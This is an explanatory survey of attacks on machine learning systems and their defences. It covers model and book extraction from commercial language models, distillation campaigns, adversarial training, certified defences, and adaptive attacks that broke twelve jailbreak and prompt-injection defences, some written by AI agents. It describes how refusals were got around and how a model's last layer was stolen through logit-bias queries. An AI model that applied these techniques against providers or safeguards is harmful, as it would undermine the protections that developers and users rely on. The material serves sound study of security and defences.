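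In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. Two models refused at first, and the researchers had to get around the refusals. The table shows the share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that they recovered, counting only long passages that matched almost exactly.

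| Model | Share of the book | Refused at first? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models. Harry Potter was also unusually easy to extract. Across eleven books still in copyright, most attempts recovered 10% or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of two of them. The researchers ran the experiments in August and September 2025 and gave the companies 90 days' notice. The method still worked on some of the systems when they checked in December, after the notice period.

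Harry Potter is already on sale, so these results matter more for copyright than for secrecy. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the judges in two US cases found that training could be fair use, and also noted that the plaintiffs hadn't shown substantial copying in the models' outputs. A German court has ruled that both the output and the memorised text inside a model can infringe copyright, though that ruling is under appeal. The experiment is weaker evidence that an attacker could extract a private letter that appears once in the training data, because models memorise repeated text much more readily and the attacker may not know how the letter begins.

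### Copying a simple model exactly

Model extraction means copying a model, or learning its details, by querying it. Researchers usually trace it to a 2016 paper by Tramèr and colleagues, which showed that some online models returned enough information for an attacker to solve for their parameters.

The toy fraud detector has three parameters, so three well-chosen queries are enough. If the bank reveals the probability of fraud, p, the attacker can recover the score with z = ln(p / (1 − p)):

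| Query | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $200 at home | 4.74% | −3 |
| $400 at home | 11.92% | −2 |
| $400 abroad | 50% | 0 |

An extra $200 adds 1 to the score, so the weight on each hundred dollars is 0.5. A $200 payment at home scores −3, and the amount contributes 1 of that, so the constant is −4. Making the payment abroad adds 2. Tramèr's group used the same idea on Amazon's service and needed 650 queries and just over a minute to copy a model that read handwritten digits.

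Hiding the probabilities makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. An attacker who sees only "approved" or "blocked" can search for the amounts where the decision changes. This reveals only the ratios between the parameters, because doubling all three would leave every decision the same. But the ratios are enough to predict what the bank will approve.

Large neural networks have too many parameters and layers for this algebra, so attackers usually collect a model's outputs and train their own model on them, as Papernot's group did to prepare evasion attacks. The copy can be useful even if it doesn't match the original on every input.

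### Stealing the last layer of a commercial model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used ordinary queries to recover exact information about OpenAI's models by attacking the last layer. A language model's last layer takes a list of numbers representing the prompt and turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The length of this list, called the hidden dimension, is much smaller than the vocabulary. The smallest LLaMA model, for example, has a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

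Imagine a model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2. Each token has two weights in the last layer. The model multiplies them by the two numbers for the prompt and adds the results. Prompt A produces the numbers (2, 1), prompt B produces (1, 3) and prompt C produces (4, 7):

| Token | Weights | Score, prompt A | Score, prompt B | Score, prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
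| no | 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| maybe | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| never | 1, −1 | 1 | −2 | −3 |

The attacker sees only the scores. But each score for prompt C equals the score for A plus twice the score for B. For "maybe", that is 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. Every further prompt will also give a mixture of A and B, because each prompt's scores come from two numbers. The rank is the largest number of columns you can pick so that none is a mixture of the others. Here the rank is 2, the same as the hidden dimension.

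The scores also partly reveal the weights. The attacker can use columns A and B as the weights, which gives "yes" the weights 2 and 1. A model with those weights would produce the same scores if its numbers for the three prompts were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2). No query can distinguish that model from the original, so the weights the attack recovers for the layer may differ from the original ones in a way that different numbers for the prompts would offset.

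Because of rounding errors, no column in a real model is a perfect mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore measured how much the scores varied in each independent direction and looked for a sharp drop. They first tested the method on six open models. For five of them, the result differed from the true hidden dimension by at most one. For GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, because that model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

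OpenAI's service returned the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to any token's score. The researchers added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that would normally have come first. They could then subtract the bias and compare the four scores with that token's. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave them the complete scores for one prompt, apart from an unknown constant added to every score, which doesn't affect the probabilities.

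| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI, which had given permission for the attack, confirmed that the dimensions were correct. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested, among other options, stopping users from combining biases and log-probabilities in the same query, since having both made the attack about ten times cheaper.

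The stolen layer is a small part of a model. In the smallest LLaMA, it would have about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. The researchers saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to extract the layers below, which aren't linear. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) argues that this difficulty comes from limits on what an attacker can learn about deeper layers from the output scores, rather than from researchers overlooking a method.

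### Training on a stronger model's answers

A company can acquire another model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed.

The amount of data can be small. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The researchers translated the answers to make 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

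US companies say some competitors query their models on a far larger scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Decoder reports Anthropic's figures as over 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot AI and 150,000 for DeepSeek. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

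Sixteen million exchanges is a huge amount of material for fine-tuning, where a few thousand good examples can make a difference. It couldn't replace pre-training, the first stage of a model's training. At 2,000 tokens each, the exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens, while large models pre-train on trillions.

### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The companies allegedly bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations",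 which hid where requests came from, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them.

China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations unfounded the next day, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) report that the Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that US companies also use, and that it threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. None of the companies that ABC News contacted responded immediately.

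Some dates in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and GPT-5 came out that August and Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek could have used answers from the two US models to train later versions of its models, but not the original R1. This doesn't disprove the wider accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with the details.

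The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. A Moonshot employee quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed out that Fable 5 became public only two weeks before K3. That is a good argument that Moonshot didn't build K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but two weeks could be enough to add some of them in a final round of fine-tuning. K3 has also sometimes called itself Claude, but this is weak evidence of distillation because the web contains many of Claude's answers and a model could learn the name from them.

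It is also unclear how much distillation explains China's progress. In a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, a US official said distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

### An attack, a breach of contract or normal practice?

Distillation isn't illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models. Breaking those terms is a matter of contract law. RNBO's *DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT fuels debate over AI building blocks* (2025) quotes Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, who doubted that OpenAI would have much of a case even if DeepSeek had trained on its data. Experts quoted by Shen argue that copyright doesn't protect the outputs, so copying them isn't theft of intellectual property.

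Critics also accuse the US companies of hypocrisy because they trained their own models on other people's work without asking. Fortune (2026) discusses Anthropic's complaint alongside its $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books. The comparison is a fair criticism of the US companies' moral position, but it doesn't show whether the Chinese companies did anything wrong.

The argument for calling the campaigns an attack depends mostly on how the companies got access. They used false accounts and disguised their locations, which makes the campaigns look more like an intrusion. If a permitted customer sent exactly the same questions and trained a rival on the answers, it would look like an ordinary breach of contract. Lawfare treats "distillation attack" and "model extraction attack" as the same thing, and the US agencies described the campaigns using MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of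 methods for attacking AI systems. Just Security adds a national-security argument, that the copied abilities could reach China's military.

US hacking law doesn't clearly settle the matter either. On the narrow reading that Siva Kumar's group favoured, this law doesn't cover copying a model through permitted queries. It's less clear whether the law covers using false accounts to get around a ban on a whole country.

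### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a trained model, and so how much anyone can learn about that record by querying it. Dwork and colleagues introduced the idea in 2006. Take two sets of training data, D and D′, that differ by one record. A training method is differentially private if, for every set of possible models S:

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

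Here ε measures the loss of privacy, not the size of a perturbation, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. A smaller ε makes the two results harder to tell apart.

The definition of differential privacy limits how well membership inference can work. With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so a test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag at most about 2.7% of members. With ε = 8, the factor is nearly 3,000, so the formula guarantees nothing about that test. Protection is often better in practice than the formula guarantees, but the evidence for this comes from experiments with known attacks.

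The usual method, which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, caps how much any one record can change the model in each training step, then adds random noise to the combined change. For the fraud detector, the cap stops one strange payment from moving the weights far, and the noise hides whether that payment was in the training data.

Both changes make the model less accurate. In the 2016 experiments, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.3% to 97% with ε = 8 and to 90% with ε = 0.5. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, it fell from 80% to 73% with ε = 8. Later methods reduced the drop in accuracy, but it is still large for language models. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with ε of at most 2. Google said it was about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier and found no detectable memorisation in it. The guarantee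 covered single stretches of 1,024 tokens, so it is weaker for a secret that appears in many documents.

Differential privacy does not prevent model extraction. An attacker can copy the behaviour of a model trained with it as easily as that of any other model, because it protects individual training records, not what the model learned from them as a whole.

### Rate limits and query monitoring

A rate limit helps only if the attack needs many queries. It could slow an attempt to steal a model's last layer, which has taken up to tens of millions of queries. It wouldn't stop someone from copying the toy fraud detector with three queries, or from checking whether one record was in the training data.

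Attackers can also divide the work across accounts. Anthropic's figures work out to an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer might have in a few weeks. A provider has to link the accounts to catch such a campaign. Carlini and colleagues warn that keeping a shared record of everyone's queries creates privacy risks, and that attackers have often beaten published methods of detecting suspicious queries.

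The US agencies recommend looking for signs of distillation such as accounts that never go idle, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, and groups of accounts that behave alike, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A provider can then make the stolen data less valuable by sending suspects to a weaker model or limiting the reasoning in the answers, without telling them. But a company running automated software all night can look much like a distillation campaign, so an honest customer may end up paying for worse answers without knowing why.

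## How well do defences hold up?

After more than ten years of research, the best-defended image classifiers still get about a quarter of small photographs wrong under attack. Some defences have a mathematical guarantee, but it covers only small changes of one kind. Many others looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them. Defences for language models have a similar record, although recent safeguards have made some attacks take more time and resources.

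### Training on the worst perturbation

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that an attack has already altered. Mądry and colleagues described it as two nested problems:

minimise over θ: the average of [ maximum over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, f is the model, x is an image, y is its correct label and L is the loss. The perturbation, δ, has to stay within a size limit. The inner problem is to find the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to find weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network, so the training program approximates a solution by running a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) on each image. It adjusts the weights using the altered images, then repeats the process on the next batch with the new weights.

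Suppose the bank trains its toy fraud detector this way and assumes that a thief can change an amount by up to $200. For the $600 payment abroad labelled "fraud", the worst permitted change lowers the amount to $400. The score falls from 1 to 0, and the loss rises from 0.31 to 0.69. The program calculates the slopes at $400, so the weight on the amount rises from 0.5 to 0.52, rather than to 0.516 as in ordinary training. But training never includes the thief's $300 payments, because they are outside the limit.

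*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that running the usual ten-step attack on every image makes each training step take nine times as much computing. Training the paper's best network took 300 million artificial images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By the paper's method of estimating, that is at least a fortieth of the computing used to train the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA language model, even though the network only sorts tiny photographs into ten categories.

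Researchers compare such networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a network from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) as the most robust on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value can change by up to 8/255. That network is the Bartoldson network, modified after training. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) came close with a different type of network.

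| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues (2017) | 87.3% | 45.8% (20 steps of PGD) |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| Amini and colleagues | 93.63% | 75.28% |

Recent gains have been small. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports a new training method that raised a smaller network's robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86%.

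Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computing power researchers use. They estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end GPUs. The estimate extrapolates about a billion-fold from their largest experiment, so the exact figure deserves little trust. In a small test, people also got about 10% of the attacked images wrong, because the attack had changed those images so much that the original label no longer fitted. A perfect score is therefore not a sensible goal.

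### What robustness costs in accuracy

Adversarial training discourages a network from using the faint but useful patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied, so it should lose some accuracy on ordinary images. Papers on robust networks rarely report how much. Bunzel compared 186 of them with ordinary networks:

| Images and limit on changes | Average robust accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary network | Gap to an ordinary network of similar design |
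|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ limit of 8/255 | 53.4% | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 limit of 0.5 | 76.4% | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), L∞ limit of 8/255 | 32.1% | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ limit of 4/255 | 46.7% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The last column is the fairer comparison, since the best ordinary networks often have newer designs. However, for about half of the robust networks, Bunzel had no figure for the same design and used a related one. With exact matches only, the gap on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points.

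The top-ranked network on RobustBench makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered CIFAR-10 images as the best ordinary network, which is 99.5% accurate. Ordinary networks of roughly the same design as the RobustBench leader are 95% to 96% accurate, only about two percentage points better than it. But that comparison probably understates how much accuracy a network loses by being made robust, because the robust network had hundreds of millions of extra training images.

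The trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy varies with the training setup and the size of the network. Wu and colleagues varied β, a setting that controls how strongly training favours robustness. Raising β from 2 to 3 lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.21% to 94.35% and raised robust accuracy by only 0.09 points. Raising it to 6 lowered both. Using a larger network and five times as much training raised both to the figures in the first table.

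Whether a robust network is worth its lower accuracy on normal images depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an ordinary network classifies 99.5% of normal images correctly and none of the attacked ones, while a robust network classifies 93.6% of normal images and 75.3% of attacked ones correctly. The robust network makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 7% of all images are attacks. Even if attacks are rarer than that, a bank might choose the robust network if a successful attack costs it far more than a mistake on a normal image.

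### A guarantee from random noise

A robust accuracy of 75% means that AutoAttack failed on 75% of the images, but a better attack might succeed on some of those. Certified defences provide a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed on the images counted as robust.

The best-known method for large images is randomised smoothing. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the winning answer can't change if the perturbation's L2 size is less than:

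R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here p₁ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p₂ is the probability for the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, 99% of a bell curve lies below the point 2.326 standard deviations above its centre, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326. If σ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.99 and p₂ is 0.01:

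R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

The formula has a geometric explanation. Changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The worst case is a flat boundary between the two labels, with the attacker moving the cloud straight towards it. If 99% of the copies are on the correct side, the boundary is 2.326 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 1.16. The attacker has to move the image that far before the vote is tied.

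An L2 distance of 1.16 would let an attacker change every value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by about 5/255. Changing every value by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of 1.74, so this certificate doesn't cover it. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 1.16 allows an average change of less than one brightness step.

In practice, the defender has to estimate the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Suppose σ is 0.5, the confidence level is 99.9% and every noisy copy gets the same label. The defender can certify a radius of only 0.75 with 100 copies. Using 10,000 copies increases the radius to 1.60, but the network then has to run 10,000 times for each image. The noise also makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images.

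The certificate leaves out several kinds of failure:

- It doesn't cover larger changes or every kind of small-looking change. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that this type of noise certifies only a region defined by L2 distance, although researchers have developed versions for other shapes. A sticker or a slight rotation can easily fall outside the region.
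- It doesn't show that the answer is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes adversarial examples that themselves come with a certificate, so the wrong label is guaranteed to survive small changes.
- It takes the trained network as given. If an attacker has poisoned the training data or replaced the weights, the proof can certify the resulting network's mistakes.
- It doesn't apply directly to text, where an attacker replaces whole words and can write a prompt of any length.

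Zhang adds that certified methods with useful guarantees for small models often don't scale well to larger, more realistic ones.

### Defences that only hide the gradient

A defence can seem to stop an attack when it has only made the attack's calculations fail. Suppose the bank rounds every amount down to a multiple of $100 before scoring it. Changing a $650 payment by one cent no longer changes the score, so the slope is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A test that used only PGD would find no successful attacks. But a $300 payment still gets through, and a thief can find it by trying different amounts or by calculating the slopes without the rounding.

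Some defences hide the gradients that attackers use to craft adversarial inputs but leave the model vulnerable, which is called gradient masking. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on it. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues tested whether researchers had learned from this, and broke all thirteen of the newer defences they chose. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, acknowledges one improvement: ten of the thirteen papers had included an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. But those attacks were too weak, and the defences had mostly failed for the same reason as before. Some of the papers had even included long arguments that their results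 didn't come from gradient masking.

Carlini partly blames incentives. A researcher who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish. Each major machine learning conference was also receiving 50 to 100 papers on defences, too many for the few reviewers who knew how to check them.

If an attack that doesn't use gradients does better than PGD, the gradients are probably misleading. This check is relevant to the RobustBench leader because Amini and colleagues modified the network after training in a way that masks gradients. When a signal inside the network is close to its average, their method replaces it with the average, so small changes to the signal have no effect. They acknowledge the masking, and the modified network still did better than the original against attacks that don't use gradients. An attack designed for the method lowered the modified network's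 robust accuracy slightly, but not to the original's level. Part of its 1.6-point lead over the original may therefore come from masking, and the 74.97% that Wu and colleagues reported may be the safer record.

### Twelve language-model defences

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published a similar test of defences for language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025). They tested 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They used four kinds of adaptive attack: gradient-based optimisation, a language model trained to write better attacks, repeated alteration of the most promising prompts, and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

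| Type of defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | Marks trusted text, repeats the user's request or adds a protective prompt | Above 95% for all three |
| Training (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign) | Trains the model to resist examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering (Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard) | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
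| Secret checks (Data Sentinel, MELON) | Runs a hidden test to see whether outside text has changed what the model does | Over 80% for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

The Data Sentinel figure is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task, and the attack evaded the defence every time. The attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker had no knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker knew about it. In a selected group of scenarios, the prompt-altering attack succeeded 69% of the time, and at least one human attacker succeeded in every scenario.

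A fixed test can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Attacks from a standard collection succeeded against Meta SecAlign 2% of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Such collections contain prompts that worked on earlier models. Developers can train a model on similar prompts, or adjust a filter until it catches them, without making new attacks any harder.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort a real attack would take. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and those attacking filters could see each filter's confidence score, which a commercial service might hide. They also used different tests for different defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. They still recommend filters as one part of a system, because filters are easy to add and they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

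### How well AI systems find the weaknesses

Designing an attack for each defence takes skilled work, which AI agents can now partly do. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code for 75 defences of image classifiers and asked them to write a working attack on each. Fifty-one of the defences came from research projects and 24 from a course that teaches people to break defences. An agent succeeded if it reduced a classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

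| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best group of agents combined | 87% | 37% |

In an earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), one of the better agents, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 research defences running in a usable form, obtained usable gradients for 22 and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

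Many of these failures were programming problems, and later models are much better at programming, so the scores probably understate what agents can do at the end of 2026. Memorised attacks probably don't explain the results. Some of the defences had published attacks that a model might have seen in training, but giving an agent the attack paper didn't help it much.

Agents can also improve the attack methods themselves. *Claudini* (2026), by Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, describes agents that outperformed more than 30 earlier algorithms, mostly by recombining them. Against a version of Meta SecAlign, the new algorithms had a success rate of 100%, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. The researchers had access to the model's weights, so this doesn't show that an outsider could do the same to a commercial model. They argue that every new defence should have to survive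 this kind of automated attack.

*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) tested AI-discovered attacks on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, running several models. With one attempt per case, the attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best existing search method.

The best commercial models resist automated jailbreaks better than one might expect from these figures. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried to get harmful answers to 7,826 requests. Disguising a request with a fixed trick almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. The strongest method got harmful answers from Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the requests and from Fable 5 on at most 6.1%. It often needed only one or two rounds of revision, with no human expert involved.

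### Are language models getting harder to attack?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that robustness is harder to define, achieve and measure for language models than for image classifiers. An image test has a correct label and a limit on how far the attacker may change each pixel, such as 8/255 of its range. In a jailbreak test, people disagree about which answers are harmful, and the attacker can write anything.

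Adversarial training and certificates are hard to adapt to language models because there is no set limit on how much an attacker can change the input. On images, projected gradient descent (PGD) finds damaging changes more reliably than people do, so a training program can use it to generate attacks. On language models, people still often find attacks that automated methods miss. Developers therefore tend to train on known attacks, which may not prepare a model for new ones.

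Measuring success is also difficult. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but the judge can be wrong, and an attacker can fool it. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, it will remove the answers the judge would have counted as failures and miss the same harmful answers the judge misses. A defence can also get a perfect safety score by refusing every request. Companies change their models without announcing it, so another team may be unable to repeat a test a month later.

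Rando and colleagues consider the objection that these difficulties are a sign of progress, because researchers have moved from artificial problems to real ones. An 8/255 limit on changes to each pixel was always a simplification. The objection is a good reason to study the real problems, but it doesn't help measure whether they are getting smaller.

The better evidence of progress comes from systems with several safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic reported that classifiers checking both prompts and answers cut the success rate of a set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It then invited the public to attack a demonstration version, and participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Four got through all eight levels. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across harmful biology questions on one model,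 and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

Progress varies between models. On the earlier Gray Swan test that Schneier quotes, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded almost as often as attacks on its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna, a less capable version, succeeded more than twice as often, with a success rate of 43.9% within 15 attempts.

Filters trained on similar examples tend to miss the same attacks, so combining them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Three filters that each missed 10% of attacks independently would together let through only 0.1%. An attacker can also search for a prompt that passes all three, and Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several filters combined. Designs such as CaMeL add a different kind of protection by limiting an agent's actions in ways that don't depend on recognising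 the attack.

Both sides' findings can be correct because they measure different things. Nasr and colleagues would count a defence as broken whether the attack took ten minutes or seven hours, but that difference matters to a company whose attackers will give up after an hour. Rando and colleagues accept that typical attacks have become harder, but see little improvement against the most determined attackers. They also warn that complicated, secret safeguards are hard for outsiders to test. Seven hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for a casual attacker, but not for a criminal group that can reuse the result. Automated attackers may also need less time.

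## How often are these attacks used outside research?

Criminals attack machine learning systems, but public evidence suggests they mostly use simple tricks, stolen passwords and malicious software rather than the mathematical attacks common in research papers. Nobody has a reliable rate for any type of attack, because the main records mix crimes with researchers' tests, and many victims never notice an attack or don't report it.

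### What the incident records contain

A laboratory demonstration shows that an attack works on a model the researchers control, such as the road-sign network that mistook stop signs with a yellow square for speed-limit signs. A test on a live product, such as EchoLeak, shows that an attack works on something people use, without harming anyone. Malicious use, such as the LiteLLM thefts, has real victims.

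MITRE's ATLAS catalogue includes case studies based on real attacks or realistic red-team exercises (MITRE, 2024). *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) found 26, covering 2016 to 2024. The catalogue had 33 by September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025) and 57 by August 2026, according to EC-Council (2026), a security training company. MITRE labels each case an exercise or an incident. Of the 33 cases listed by September 2025, exercises outnumbered incidents by roughly two to one.

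The rise from 33 to 57 case studies is weak evidence that attacks are becoming more common, because the way cases are collected also changed. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with 16 companies that helped add more than 20 case studies and made new ones easier to submit. MITRE also began updating the catalogue every month.

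Even the cases labeled as incidents are not all crimes. In one, an outside researcher got into the private code of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, because a misconfigured server let anyone register an account.

ATLAS also grades each technique by the evidence behind it. "Feasible" means it has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a realistic test, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. One incident is enough for the top grade, so the grade doesn't show how often attackers use a technique.

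The AI Incident Database, which collects press reports, gives a much larger number. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* reports that searching the database for words such as "attack" returned 254 results from 2018 to 2024. But the database covers every kind of harm involving AI, so such a search can also pick up deepfakes and other crimes committed with AI rather than against it.

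Neither collection can be used to calculate a rate. A company that loses money because an attacker fooled its fraud detector usually has no duty to tell the public how it happened, and may have recorded the loss as an ordinary error. But researchers and security companies want publicity for what they find. In September 2024, MITRE launched a website where companies can share incidents, which may reduce underreporting. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many systems attackers tried and failed to fool, which nobody records.

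### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems, and that security teams have therefore given little priority to the defences researchers propose. The team included people from industry, and some of its best evidence came from a security company's phishing detector.

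*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector of this type, which compares a web page's appearance with that of well-known brands' genuine sites. If a page looks very similar to PayPal's site, for example, but isn't identical, the detector treats it as phishing. If it looks very different from every brand's site, the detector lets it through. Pages in between go to a queue for staff to check, because blocking them automatically would cause too many false alarms. A phisher therefore only has to make a page look a bit less like the original to avoid being blocked automatically.

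More than 9,000 phishing pages evaded one company's detector in a single month. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 pages that the detector had handled poorly in July 2022, and two researchers tried to work out how each had evaded it. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the results. The most common tactics were changing the style of the imitated company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20), while another 16 pages left out the name. A phisher can use any of these tactics in minutes without knowing anything about the model.

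This is good evidence that simple methods work, but it doesn't prove that nobody uses gradients. The two researchers had to guess the phishers' intentions from the finished pages. Some of the blurry logos may be bad copies that happened to confuse the detector. A phisher who used gradients might have made changes too faint for the researchers to see.

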